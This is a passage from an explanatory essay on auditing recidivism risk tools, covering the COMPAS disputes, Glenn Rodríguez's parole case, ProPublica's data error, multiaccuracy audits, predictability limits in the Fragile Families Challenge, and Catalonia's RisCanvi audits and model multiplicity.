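Other objections concerned the reconstruction itself. COMPAS counts arrests, but Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, the relationship between criminal history and the general score became somewhat clearer, so using charges had caused part of its apparent weakness. Jackson and Mendoza also pointed out that the models meant to exclude age still included age at first arrest, which is correlated with age. Rudin and colleagues answered that they had found no separate effect of age at first arrest. This answer is incomplete because a variable can have no effect of its own in the formula and still carry information about age.

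The two sides also disagreed about the questionnaire's length. With 137 items and independent errors at a rate of 1%, about 75% of forms would contain at least one mistake and about 40% would contain two or more. Rudin and colleagues had overstated the problem, arguing that with more than 100 questions, the same error rate could put several wrong entries on almost every form. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to an article that compared COMPAS with lay people, equivant says that most of the 137 items describe a person's needs and are not used in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violent score uses at most 26 items. At the same error rate, about 23% of people would have a mistake in at least one of those.

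Jackson and Mendoza added that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. Rudin and colleagues replied that the person being scored lacks this access, a problem that a man in a New York prison had already faced.

### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

Glenn Rodríguez was 16 when police arrested him for his part in an armed robbery in which a car dealership employee died. He was convicted of second-degree murder. When he went before the parole board in July 2016, he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction and had trained service dogs for wounded veterans. The board denied him parole, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct among its concerns. Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer he had written to for help, told his story in Washington Monthly in 2017.

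The dispute was over question 19, which asks the evaluator whether the person appears "to have notable disciplinary issues". Rodríguez's evaluator had ticked "yes". Rodríguez could see the answer but not its weight, so he could not tell whether it had affected the result. He asked other prisoners to show him their forms and found one man whose answers matched his except on question 19. Staff then reassessed another prisoner and changed that answer from "yes" to "no", and the man's score fell from 8 to 1.

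Rodríguez had in effect tested the tool by changing one input and watching the output. He could do so only because other prisoners shared their papers and staff happened to redo one assessment. The evidence is limited because it rests on his account and concerns another man's score, but a fall of seven points on a ten-point scale is hard to dismiss.

He complained to a supervisor, and in September the rehabilitation coordinator agreed in writing that the answer should change and that the board should not see the old form again. But he was not reassessed. He filed a formal grievance, which also failed, and went back to the board in January 2017 with the same high score. This time the commissioners granted parole, noting that he had been 16 at the time of the crime and was still young enough to rebuild his life.

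Rudin and colleagues write that Rodríguez failed because he could not show that the error had affected his score. But in Wexler's account, which draws on Rodríguez's letter and an interview, he had persuaded the coordinator, and the obstacle was that nobody entered the correction and reran the software. Publishing the formula would have made his case easier to prove, but it would not have given him a right to a new score.

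The answer to question 19 is also hard to classify as an input error. An auditor can check a birth date against a certificate, but question 19 asks for the evaluator's opinion. Rodríguez could show only that this opinion conflicted with his prison disciplinary record, which is a separate item on the form. He also noticed that some men with recent violence on their records had a "no" for question 19 and low scores. An auditor could automatically list every form on which the evaluator's opinion conflicts with the official record, and then ask a person to review those cases.

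Even with a correct answer, the score would have estimated his chance of misconduct in prison, while the board was deciding whether to release him. Recomputing the score would not reveal this kind of mistake. Rudin and colleagues report a similar mismatch in Broward County, where courts used the parole version of the score for pretrial decisions.

### Mistakes in the audits

The largest known mistake by the people who checked COMPAS is in the data ProPublica compiled to study reoffending within two years, a file that many later researchers have used. Barenstein's *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traces the mistake to a missing cutoff date.

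ProPublica's criminal records ended around 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. Of these people, the journalists removed those who had not reoffended, since they still might, but kept those who had. Everyone in the file who was scored in the last nine months of 2014 was therefore a reoffender. Barenstein found the problem by plotting the number of people by score date.

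ProPublica's file had 7,214 people, of whom 45.1% had reoffended. Applying the same cutoff date to everyone removes about 1,000 reoffenders and lowers the recidivism rate to 36.2%. ProPublica had kept over 40% more reoffenders than it should have.

The mistake hardly affects ProPublica's main result. The false positive rate uses only people who did not reoffend, and the cutoff removes none of them. The false negative rate changes little, because the extra reoffenders had much the same mix of low and high scores as the others. But the mistake inflates the share of high-scoring people who reoffend, which matters for the developer's defence. It would also mislead anyone checking calibration, because a tool that correctly predicted an average risk of 36% would appear to understate risk by nine percentage points.

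ProPublica had published its raw data and analysis code, but not the code that prepared the data for analysis, which contained the mistake. Outsiders could find the mistake because the raw data were available, but it took three years.

Rudin and colleagues made a smaller mistake in their 2018 preprint, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, which criticised ProPublica for assuming that scores fall in a straight line with age. ProPublica had used three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). The published version corrects this and argues that the bands are also too crude. It estimates that the age component of the general score differs by almost 0.8 between a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old, who fall in the same band. Black defendants in the data were younger on average, so a crude measure of age can make race appear to matter more than it does.

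Some errors come from the records, and better code cannot remove them. The Broward County files often show a person starting probation twice in a row with no end date in between. Rudin and colleagues had to guess, so they counted an offence as committed on probation if it came within 365 days after a start or 30 days before an end. Some people had two scores from the same day, and the files did not show which one the court had used. The outcome is uncertain too, because a new charge records what police and prosecutors did, not whether the person offended. An audit therefore counts a low score as correct when someone offends without being caught, and a high score as correct when an innocent person is charged. If police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, these errors will be uneven, and a larger sample will not correct them.

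### What an auditor needs to see

The errors that an auditor can find depend on which materials are available.

| Materials | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Scores and later outcomes | Calibration, ranking and error rates for groups |
| Completed forms and source records | Input errors in one person's case |
| Completed forms, scores and the formula | Implementation errors, and whether a wrong input changed the score |
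| Permission to rescore altered forms | How much a single answer matters, without seeing the formula |

ProPublica had scores and outcomes, and its figures describe groups. Rodríguez had his own form and knew his disciplinary record, so he could dispute an input, but he needed other prisoners' forms to show that the input mattered. Rudin and colleagues had scores, outcomes and some source records, but no completed forms.

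Publishing the formula helps only if someone also checks the inputs. Rudin and colleagues cite a California case involving a simple scoring system. Someone entered a much shorter criminal history than the defendant had, the court released him before trial, and he murdered a bystander. Comparing the form with the court record would have exposed the mistake, but recomputing the score would not.

An agency that uses COMPAS is in the best position to combine these materials. It holds the forms and source records, often learns the outcomes, and, according to Northpointe, also has the scoring logic. It is less clear how much agencies use this access. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a recent evaluation at a New Mexico jail, notes that the previous validation there dates from 2020 and credits it to Jackson and Mendoza, the developer's own researchers.

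Outsiders may have to sue to get the formula. In 2018, people serving life sentences in New York for crimes they committed as minors sued the state's parole board. They argued that COMPAS sometimes counts youth against a person and that the commissioners relied on it without knowing how it treats age. In February 2021 the court ordered Northpointe to hand over the regression models for its general and violent scores and the data used to build and standardise them. The plaintiffs wanted Rudin to examine the material, but Northpointe objected that giving it to an outspoken critic would threaten the company's existence.

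In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected the objection. It reasoned that the plaintiffs' lawyers could not understand the models without an expert, and that Rudin had never worked for a competitor. Rudin had to keep the files on a password-protected computer and delete them when the case ended. Neither she nor the lawyers could show them to the plaintiffs or file them publicly.

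Under those terms, an expert can examine the formula for the court, but the prisoners whose scores depend on it still cannot see it. In February 2023 the judge told both sides to discuss a settlement, and they were in mediation that May. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Flores v. Stanford* page still lists the case as ongoing.

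## Can a second model predict where the first is wrong?

An auditor who cannot obtain a tool's formula, as happened with COMPAS, may still have the recorded facts and later outcomes of many people the tool has scored. The auditor can use this data to train a second model to predict which of the tool's predictions will be wrong. How much such an audit can find depends on whether the tool made full use of the recorded facts and whether the auditor has information that the tool lacked.

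### Two models with the same facts

Suppose a tool correctly estimates the probability p(x) that people with the recorded facts x will reoffend, and an agency predicts reoffending for everyone above 50%. Someone below 50% is predicted not to reoffend, so the prediction is wrong with probability p(x). For someone above 50%, it is wrong with probability 1 − p(x). The chance of error is therefore the smaller of p(x) and 1 − p(x), which never exceeds 50%.

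An auditor who sees only x can say how uncertain each prediction is. A "no" for someone with a 10% risk will be wrong one time in ten, and a "no" for someone with a 45% risk nearly half the time. But the auditor never has grounds to reverse a prediction, because the opposite prediction is at least as likely to be wrong. For 100 people with a 35% risk, the tool predicts "no" every time and makes 35 errors. If the auditor changes ten predictions to "yes", about 3.5 will be right and 6.5 wrong, so the expected number of errors rises to 38. Choosing the ten more carefully doesn't help, since all 100 people have the same recorded facts. A list of the uncertain cases also adds nothing to the tool's output, because anyone can see how close a score is to 50%.

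The chance that a label is wrong can exceed 50% if the agency sets its threshold at a value other than 50%. With a threshold of 30%, for example, people with a 35% risk are labeled "high risk", and the label is wrong for 65% of them. Reversing their labels would make more predictions correct but would also override the agency's choice of threshold.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) give a more general version of this argument in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They call people "observationally identical" if they share all the recorded facts, and they divide a prediction's expected squared error into two parts. Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among observationally identical people. Learning error is the squared gap between the predicted value and the true average for those people. For a yes-or-no event with a 35% probability,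 the irreducible error is 0.35 × 0.65, or 0.2275. If the tool predicts 45%, the learning error adds 0.10², or 0.01, for a total of 0.2375. A second model with the same facts can remove only the 0.01 of learning error.

This leaves an auditor two ways to improve on the tool. The tool's probabilities may be wrong for some group, which is learning error the auditor can find. Or the auditor may have facts the tool lacked, which can separate people who looked identical to the tool into groups with different risks.

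### Training a model on the tool's residuals

*Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) describes an audit that searches for groups whose scores are wrong on average. The auditor needs a fairly small sample of people with known outcomes and the ability to run the prediction tool, but not its code.

The auditing model learns to predict the tool's residuals. A residual is the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For someone with a 35% score, the residual is −0.65 if they reoffend and 0.35 if they do not. If 35 out of 100 people with this score reoffend, the residuals add up to zero. But suppose 20 of the 100 are under 25, and 12 of those 20 reoffend. Their residuals add up to 12 × (−0.65) + 8 × 0.35 = −5, an average of −0.25. The tool understates this group's risk by 25 percentage points and overstates the risk of the other 80 people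 by about 6. An auditing model that receives age as an input can learn this pattern.

To define the standard precisely, the auditor first chooses a class of tests. Each test c gives every person a number between −1 and 1, such as 1 for people under 25 and 0 for everyone else. A tool f is multiaccurate, with tolerance α, if every test in the class satisfies

average of c(x) × (f(x) − y) ≤ α

where y is the outcome and the average covers the whole population. The class can also include the negative of each test, so that the condition limits errors in both directions.

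Small groups get weaker protection because the error is averaged over the whole population. If α is 0.01, scores can be off on average by up to 2 percentage points for a group that makes up half the population, and by up to 20 for a group that makes up 5%.

The algorithm that Kim and colleagues propose, Multiaccuracy Boost, works in rounds:

1. It divides people into those whom the tool originally scored above 50% and those at or below 50%, because false positives and false negatives may have different causes.
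2. A simple learning method, such as a small decision tree, looks for a pattern in the residuals of the whole sample and of each part separately.
3. The algorithm selects the strongest of these patterns and stops if its strength is at most α.
4. Otherwise it multiplies each affected person's score by e^(−η × h(x)) and rescales the result. Here h(x) is the residual that the auditing model predicts for the person, and η sets the size of the step.
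5. It returns to the second step with fresh data.

With η = 1, a predicted residual of −0.25 multiplies a 35% score by 1.28, which gives about 45% before rescaling.

Kim and colleagues prove that the process ends after a limited number of rounds, and that the final scores satisfy every test in the class if the learning method is good enough at finding patterns of that kind. They also prove that, in any group the auditor tests, the corrections cannot raise the share of wrong yes-or-no predictions above three times its original level plus a margin that depends on α.

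A tool with wrong scores can pass this audit if its errors cancel out within each group. Suppose the tool gives half the people under 25 a 20% risk and the other half a 40% risk, but 30% of each half reoffends. The average prediction for people under 25 is exactly right, though every score is wrong. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) define a stricter standard, multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. This tool would fail it, because the scores must be calibrated inside every group in the class, not just right on average. The researchers prove that an auditor can correct any predictor to meet this standard without making it less accurate overall.

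### Why the guarantee stops at groups

Meeting either standard doesn't prove that an individual's score is correct, because one outcome cannot show whether a probability was right. To pass every conceivable test, a tool would have to predict each person's outcome exactly, and Kim and colleagues point out that this is impossible to learn from a small sample. Even for a fairly large group, an auditor needs known outcomes for about 350 members to estimate a reoffending rate near 35% to within 5 points either way, with 95% confidence.

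The auditor must also be able to identify the group beforehand. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with forecasts made a year ahead for ten winter days in two cities. The forecast is an 80% chance of rain each day in city A and 20% in city B. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B, matching the forecasts. The forecast was far too high for A's two dry days, but nobody could have told those days apart from the rainy ones in advance. Likewise, nobody could have identified beforehand the 805 black defendants in Broward County who had medium or high COMPAS scores and did not reoffend, since only their later conduct distinguishes them from the others with such scores.

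A residual audit can justify changing the scores of a whole group. In Bernalillo County, for example, an audit that included age could measure how far the Public Safety Assessment's extra points for youth overstate risk. The correction would give young defendants more accurate probabilities, but each person's probability would still be a group rate. Because of selective labels, the correction would also be based only on data from people whom judges had released.

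The main experiment by Kim and colleagues used a classifier that labels faces as male or female. On a set of photographs balanced by sex and skin colour, the classifier was wrong for 39.8% of dark-skinned women and 9.9% of people overall. An audit using 855 photographs without skin-colour labels reduced these rates to 12.5% and 3.9%. On another set, the audit cut the error rate for women from 23.1% to 11.3% but, despite the protection against harm, raised it for men from 0.7% to 3.2%.

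These gains are probably larger than a court could expect. A photograph usually contains enough information to assign the label, so most of the classifier's mistakes came from learning error. A criminal record contains much less information about what a person will do next. Accuracy for the minority groups also improved when the researchers audited a model that predicts which adults earn more than $50,000 a year, but a person's income, like a photograph's label, is already a fact when the model predicts it.

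### What 160 teams could predict

If most of a tool's error is irreducible, a second model will find little to correct. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 research competition. The results provide some evidence about how reducible and irreducible error compare, though the competition concerned family life, not crime.

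The competition used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Participants received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age 9. The data came from interviews with parents, teachers and children, and from psychological tests and home visits. Participants also received six outcomes at age 15 for half the families and had to predict them for the rest. The outcomes were the child's school grades and grit (perseverance), the household's material hardship and whether it had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training.

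The organisers scored 160 teams on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. They used R², which measures how much of the squared error from predicting the average for every family is removed by a team's predictions. A score of 0 means no improvement over the average, and 1 means perfect predictions. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

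The organisers also had an expert choose four variables for a simple regression. Three described the mother when the child was born (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the outcome, or something close to it, measured when the child was 9. The best teams predicted only slightly better than this model, and many did worse.

The teams used very different methods but made similar mistakes. For each outcome, the size of the error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method. Even the two most dissimilar sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth, and combining the teams' predictions did not substantially improve accuracy. For eviction, job loss and job training, the large errors were for families that experienced the event. If one of these teams had audited another, it would probably have found little to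 correct, and their agreement about a family would have been weak evidence that both were right. The same concern applies when language models with shared errors check one another.

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) extended the exercise to 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the selected model did no better than predicting the average. A regression with a single variable was almost as good, with a median difference in R² of 0.01. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, including the parents' marital status (R² of 0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53).

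These figures do not translate directly to courts or child protection. Cantrell and colleagues predicted six years ahead, while social services often need to predict only weeks or months ahead, which is probably easier. Agencies also tend to have records on many more people, though with less information about each. On the other hand, the survey's children were all born at about the same time, so the models were not affected by the kind of changes that can occur between when an agency builds a tool and when it uses it.

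### Why the predictions failed

To find out what was missing from the data, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades, on a scale from 1.00 to 4.00, were much better or worse than the competition's most accurate model had predicted. The person leading each interview did not know the child's actual or predicted grades.

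Some surprises came from events after age 9, which information collected at that age could not have included. One girl, Bella (all the names are pseudonyms), did badly after her father died and her mother became depressed. Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75 for a term in which he attended online school from the basement and often played video games. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered.

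The survey missed other relevant facts that existed at the time. Lola had an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school while her mother was involved in illegal activities. Her predicted average was 3.04, and her actual average was 3.75. The survey also recorded some facts too coarsely. Hennessey answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of the four options, which did not convey that they fought physically and that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Her predicted average was 2.71, and her actual average was 1.25.

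These stories do not prove what changed each child's grades, because it is easy to find a plausible cause for almost any result after the fact. The missing facts differed from family to family, and the interviews did not reveal any small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

An earlier version of the study, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), explains why more data may not solve the problem. Data on more people reduce learning error but leave irreducible error unchanged. More facts about each person reduce irreducible error, but they can increase learning error, because the model has more combinations of facts to learn and fewer people with each combination. Even if an expert narrowed the survey to 1,000 variables and allowed them to interact only in pairs, a model would have to estimate 500,500 effects from a few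 thousand families.

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling such outcomes unpredictable. They argue that error is irreducible only relative to the information researchers currently have. Researchers may later measure the missing facts, record existing ones more precisely or find better models. Nobody knows how much error would remain after all these improvements, so the limit of prediction is unknown. They cite work with administrative records and with children's essays about their own lives as early signs of progress.

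This objection is correct about the future, and Lundberg and colleagues also define irreducible error relative to a given set of facts. But it doesn't weaken the case against an auditor who has only the tool's inputs today. It suggests that such an auditor should look for new information before trying a more powerful model. Cantrell and colleagues mention an example from *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026), in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than official records on a much larger population, largely because it asked people about their plans for having children. Cantrell and colleagues also leave open whether newer methods, such as models pretrained on many different tables of data, would have done better than theirs.

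### Combining COMPAS with human predictions

In *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018), Tan, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether human predictions could show where COMPAS is wrong. They used data from an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who had asked paid online workers to predict whether 1,000 Broward County defendants would reoffend within two years. The workers saw seven facts about each defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal history, and some also learned the defendant's race.

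Twenty workers assessed each defendant. Tan and colleagues counted how many predicted reoffending and halved the number, which put the human score on roughly the same ten-point scale as COMPAS. They treated a score of 5 or more on either scale as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

| Result | Share of defendants |
|---|---|
| Both predictions right | 49.0% |
| Only COMPAS right | 16.2% |
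| Only the workers right | 15.9% |
| Both predictions wrong | 18.9% |

COMPAS and the workers were each right about 65% of the time, but someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right about 81% of the time. Tan and colleagues trained a model to make that choice, using cases in which the two disagreed. Its inputs were the recorded facts about the defendant, the workers' own age, race and sex, and the two scores.

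The model was barely better than chance at choosing between the two scores. On the disputed cases, its choices gave an AUC of 0.56 when the workers did not know the defendant's race, compared with 0.55 for choosing at random. When the workers did know it, the figures were 0.58 and 0.54. These differences are well within the variation between test samples. Another model, which predicted reoffending directly from the facts and both scores, reached 0.60. Across all the defendants, the best combination had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.72 for the workers alone and 0.71 for COMPAS alone.

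The cases that COMPAS and the workers both got wrong had no distinguishing pattern. Both relied heavily on age and the number of earlier offences, and on these facts the defendants they both misjudged resembled those whom at least one judged correctly. One would expect this from the same-information argument. COMPAS uses a much longer questionnaire than the workers saw, but the extra answers seem to have added little. Chicago Booth's *Who Is Most Likely to Commit Another Crime?* reports that in Dressel and Farid's study, a formula using only age and the number of past convictions did slightly better than COMPAS.

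The experiment is not a strong test of what a judge or probation officer could contribute, because the workers had no legal experience and could not meet the defendant or read a full file. But they learned after each prediction whether it was right, an advantage judges lack. Chicago Booth describes a replication in which participants got no such feedback and performed well below COMPAS. The experiment's sample was also small, with only about a third of the 1,000 cases in dispute. Tan and colleagues recommend collecting predictions from judges in real cases, along with any additional information the judges used.

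### Pennsylvania's reliability ratings

From 2013, Pennsylvania's parole board used machine-learning predictions of prisoners' future crimes from a tool by the criminologist Richard Berk. Each prediction included an assessment of its reliability, which varied from case to case. This seems to be the Pennsylvania system that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi identified in their review.

A board can use a rating like this to decide where to spend its time and to avoid treating a 51% risk and a 95% risk as equally firm predictions of reoffending. But if the rating uses the same recorded facts as the forecast, even a very low rating is not a reason to decide the opposite, because at worst the forecast is no better than a coin toss. In that case, the board has to rely on whatever else it knows about the prisoner.

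According to Chicago Booth, Berk found that reoffending by people on parole, especially violent reoffending, fell significantly after the board began to consider the forecasts. The finding covers the forecasts as a whole, so it does not show whether the reliability ratings contributed. The board stopped using the tool in late 2019, after the state's Department of Corrections raised concerns about possible racial bias. Berk replied that this was a misreading of the results, because black and white parolees were rearrested at comparable rates. The reliability ratings, which apply to individual forecasts, could not have settled this dispute about differences between groups.

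### Choosing cases for human review

An agency might accept that a second model cannot correct individual predictions and use it only to decide which ones a person should review. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give a formula for the errors that remain among the predictions nobody reviews:

residual error = base error × (1 − share of errors caught) / (1 − share reviewed)

The base error is the share of all predictions that are wrong. An error counts as caught if the model selects it for review, even if the reviewer does not recognise it. The formula divides the number of errors not selected for review by the number of predictions not selected for review.

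Suppose a tool makes 1,000 predictions, 300 of them wrong, and the agency can review 200. If 120 of the 200 predictions that a second model selects for review are wrong, it catches 40% of the errors. That leaves 180 errors among the 800 unreviewed predictions, an error rate of 22.5%. These results depend heavily on how well the model selects cases.

| How the agency selects 200 cases | Errors in the review pile | Share of errors caught | Residual error |
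|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 60 | 20% | 30% |
| Best possible with the same facts | 100 | 33% | 25% |
| A model that catches 40% | 120 | 40% | 22.5% |
| Perfect selection | 200 | 67% | 12.5% |

The second row follows from the argument about shared information. If the tool's probabilities are right and the threshold is 50%, no prediction has more than a 50% chance of being wrong, so a review pile of 200 cases will contain on average at most 100 errors. If a second model reliably catches more than that, either the tool is miscalibrated for some group of cases or the second model has information that the tool lacks.

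A reviewer must still correct the errors selected for review. In the review pile with 100 errors and 100 correct predictions, a reviewer who is right 60% of the time leaves 80 errors. With the 200 errors outside the pile, the total is 280 errors in 1,000 predictions, down from 300 before the review. A reviewer who is right half the time leaves the total unchanged, because they introduce as many errors as they correct. People who read the same file as the tool can hardly be right more than half the time on such cases. They need information from outside the file, such as from an interview, a call to an employer or news of a recent change in the person's life.

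Review is much more promising for input errors, which a reviewer can usually settle by checking the original documents. A model that flags unlikely combinations of entries could direct the reviewer to forms that may contain errors, and the agency would soon learn how many flags were justified.

For predictions about the future, the agency can estimate the share of errors caught only from past cases with known outcomes, which exclude people who stayed in detention. It should measure that share for the number of cases it can review. Gulati and Wunder prove that the AUC reflects the average share of errors caught over every possible number of reviews, from none to all, so two models with similar AUCs can catch very different numbers of errors in the first 200 cases. Their experiments used language models' answers to mathematics problems. When only 5% of answers could be reviewed, a measure taken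 from inside the model caught 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the model's own verdict did. The measure ranked errors less well when it was trained on one set of problems and applied to another, so an agency would need to retest its selection model after a change in the tool or the caseload.

In the Broward County data, COMPAS and the online workers disagreed in 32.1% of cases. If an agency had reviewed all of these, it would have covered 46% of COMPAS's errors, and the error rate among the remaining predictions would have been 27.8%, down from 34.8% overall. COMPAS was wrong in 49.5% of the disputed cases, so the disagreements identified predictions that were little better than chance but gave reviewers almost no indication of which to reverse. The review would also have missed the 18.9% of defendants about whom both were wrong. An agency is unlikely to hire 20 people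 to assess every defendant, but it could compare several statistical models instead. Equally accurate models can also disagree about the same person, as happened with Catalonia's prison tool RisCanvi.

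## Catalonia's RisCanvi: what agreement among many models shows

An agency that compares several models to find doubtful predictions needs to know how often good models disagree and how reliable their predictions are when they agree. Researchers have studied both questions with data from RisCanvi (Catalan for "risk change"), a risk assessment tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009.

Antonio Andrés Pueyo and his team at the University of Barcelona developed RisCanvi at the request of the Catalan government. According to Desmarais (2024), in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*, it was originally meant for prisoners such as murderers and sex offenders, but prisons now use it for all prisoners.

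### How RisCanvi scores a prisoner

RisCanvi has a short version with ten factors, which rates risk as low or high, and a full version with 43 factors, which rates it as low, medium or high. Staff complete the full version if any result of the short one is high, and go directly to it for some prisoners, such as those with violent offences. Of the 43 factors, 20 are static, such as age at the first offence, and 23 are dynamic, such as level of education, and can change during the sentence.

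Each version has separate formulas for five events: self-harm, violence in prison, breaking the terms of the sentence (for example while on leave), any reoffending and violent reoffending. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the tool, prints one of them, the short formula for violence in prison. It adds 3 points each for a history of violence, bad conduct in prison and a drug or alcohol problem, and 2 for a lack of money. It subtracts 3 if a court has already sentenced the person. A sentenced man with a history of violence and no money therefore scores 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, which is below the cutoff of 5, so the formula rates him low risk. If he were still awaiting trial, the same facts would give him 5 points, enough to reach the cutoff.

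Staff are supposed to repeat the assessment every six months, though most prisoners' records have longer gaps. The results inform decisions on parole, rehabilitation programmes, and moves between stricter and more open conditions. Catalan law also requires a risk assessment before release.

Some of the 43 factors, such as the length of the sentence, can be checked against documents. Others, such as hostility, irresponsibility and a lack of viable plans for the future, depend on the evaluator's opinion, as does the answer to the disputed question 19 in COMPAS. The software is not connected to some of the prison system's other data, so it cannot automatically check even the factual entries.

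### Two outside audits

The auditing company Eticas examined RisCanvi from the outside, in what its *Automating (In)Justice* describes as a reverse-engineering audit. It interviewed prisoners, lawyers and psychologists and analysed public data on about 3,600 people released in 2015. Eticas found "substantial deficiencies" in RisCanvi's reliability and concluded that the tool failed to standardise decisions. Prisoners did not know how it worked, and many staff did not trust it. Andrés Pueyo replied that RisCanvi had changed substantially since 2015.

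The data company Dribia had much better access. It received the source code and records of 220,672 assessments, and it rebuilt all ten formulas from the documentation. It then ran the recorded answers through the rebuilt formulas and compared the resulting risk levels with those on file. Between 0.3% and 8% of the levels differed, depending on the formula. The auditors could not tell whether the code or the data caused the remaining differences.

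This recomputation audit also found that the short formula for predicting whether prisoners will break the terms of their sentence had a cutoff of 0.97 in the code but 3.20 in the documentation. The auditors used 0.97, so a close match for that formula shows that they copied the software accurately, but doesn't show that the software used the right cutoff. As it stood, the formula did not flag any of the prisoners who broke the terms of their sentence in the next six months.

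The software had no documentation, and any change to it depended on one consultant at an outside supplier. The auditors also could not find a record of how the developers had estimated the weights for general reoffending in 2017. Nobody can therefore repeat that calculation, though anyone can check whether the software applies the weights.

For general reoffending, the full version had an AUC of 0.65. Dribia Data Research counted only "high" as a prediction of reoffending, and by that measure the full version missed 81% of the people who reoffended and wrongly flagged 6% of those who did not. The short version missed 40% and wrongly flagged 31%. The two versions assess different groups of prisoners, but their AUCs are nearly equal, so much of the difference in error rates must come from the cutoffs. Andrés Pueyo told Desmarais that the people in charge can adjust this balance between false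 positives and false negatives.

The audit found no serious discrimination in the full version, but it tested only for errors that disadvantage women, foreigners and people under 30. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool flagged Spaniards about 1.8 times as often as foreigners. The audit did not count this gap as discrimination because it treated Spaniards as the reference group.

### Measuring agreement

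In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built many models that could replace RisCanvi and measured how often the models agreed.

A Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose error rate is within a small margin, ε, of the lowest achieved by any model of that type. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. If the best model misclassifies 30% of people and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model of that type that misclassifies at most 31%.

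Self-consistency is the probability that two models drawn at random from a group give the same prediction for a particular person. Suppose three models each make predictions for five people, and each is wrong about exactly one person. If all three are wrong about the same person, they agree about everyone, so self-consistency is 100% for all five people, including the one they get wrong. If each is wrong about a different person, one model disagrees with the other two about each of those three people. Only one of the three possible pairs of models agrees, so self-consistency for each of those people is 1/3. It is 100% for the other two people, and the average over all five is 60%.

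The models have the same accuracy in both cases, so accuracy alone does not determine how much they agree. Singh and Castillo prove that the average self-consistency of K models can never be lower than

1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

where μ is the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and δ is the part of μ after the decimal point. In the example, K is 3 and μ is 0.6, which gives 60%, the same as in the second case. For 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of people, the minimum is about 54%.

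Cooper, Lee and colleagues introduced self-consistency in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2024). They trained the same type of model repeatedly on different samples of the same size from one dataset. On benchmark data, including the COMPAS records, many people's predictions flipped from one retrained model to another. When that happens, a person's result depends on which sample the developers happened to use. They proposed that a system should abstain from making a prediction when its models disagree too much about someone.

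### Seventy-eight possible replacements

Singh and Castillo first had to establish who had reoffended. RisCanvi's developers count someone as a reoffender if they return to prison within five years of release to serve a sentence for a new crime. A return to prison alone is not enough, because courts are slow and people sometimes go back for an offence that predates their first term. Officials used to work through these cases by hand, so the tool often lacked recent training data.

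The researchers turned the legal rules into a program. Specialists at the Catalan justice department checked random samples of its labels and explained any mistakes, and the researchers revised the program until the labels matched. They then confirmed that it reproduced the official labels for all releases from 2010 to 2015. They also applied it to later years, which gave them 17,542 labeled releases between 2010 and 2019, about 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's current training data.

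Singh and Castillo tested their models on the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% reoffended. The training data included everyone released from 2010 to 2014, but only known reoffenders among those released from 2015 to 2018, because in 2019 nobody could yet know whether the others would stay out of prison for five years. As a result, about 55% of the people in the training data were reoffenders, nearly twice the share in the test data. Singh and Castillo chose this imbalance deliberately because models trained only on the 2010 to 2014 releases were less accurate. ProPublica had unintentionally created the same imbalance in its COMPAS data.

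Each model is a simple points system that uses RisCanvi's 43 factors. The researchers prevented any factor from working in the wrong direction, so progress in rehabilitation could never raise a score. The current tool does not guarantee this. They ran the search from ten starting points, and around each result they looked for models that were almost as accurate but had more equal error rates across age, sex and nationality. With ε set at one percentage point, they found 78 models.

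Two models drawn at random from the 78 gave the same prediction for a random person in the test data 91% of the time, far above the theoretical minimum. For nearly 70% of people, all 78 models agreed. Most disagreements were about people with scores close to the threshold. The points given for the same factor varied widely between models, so the models were not near copies of one another.

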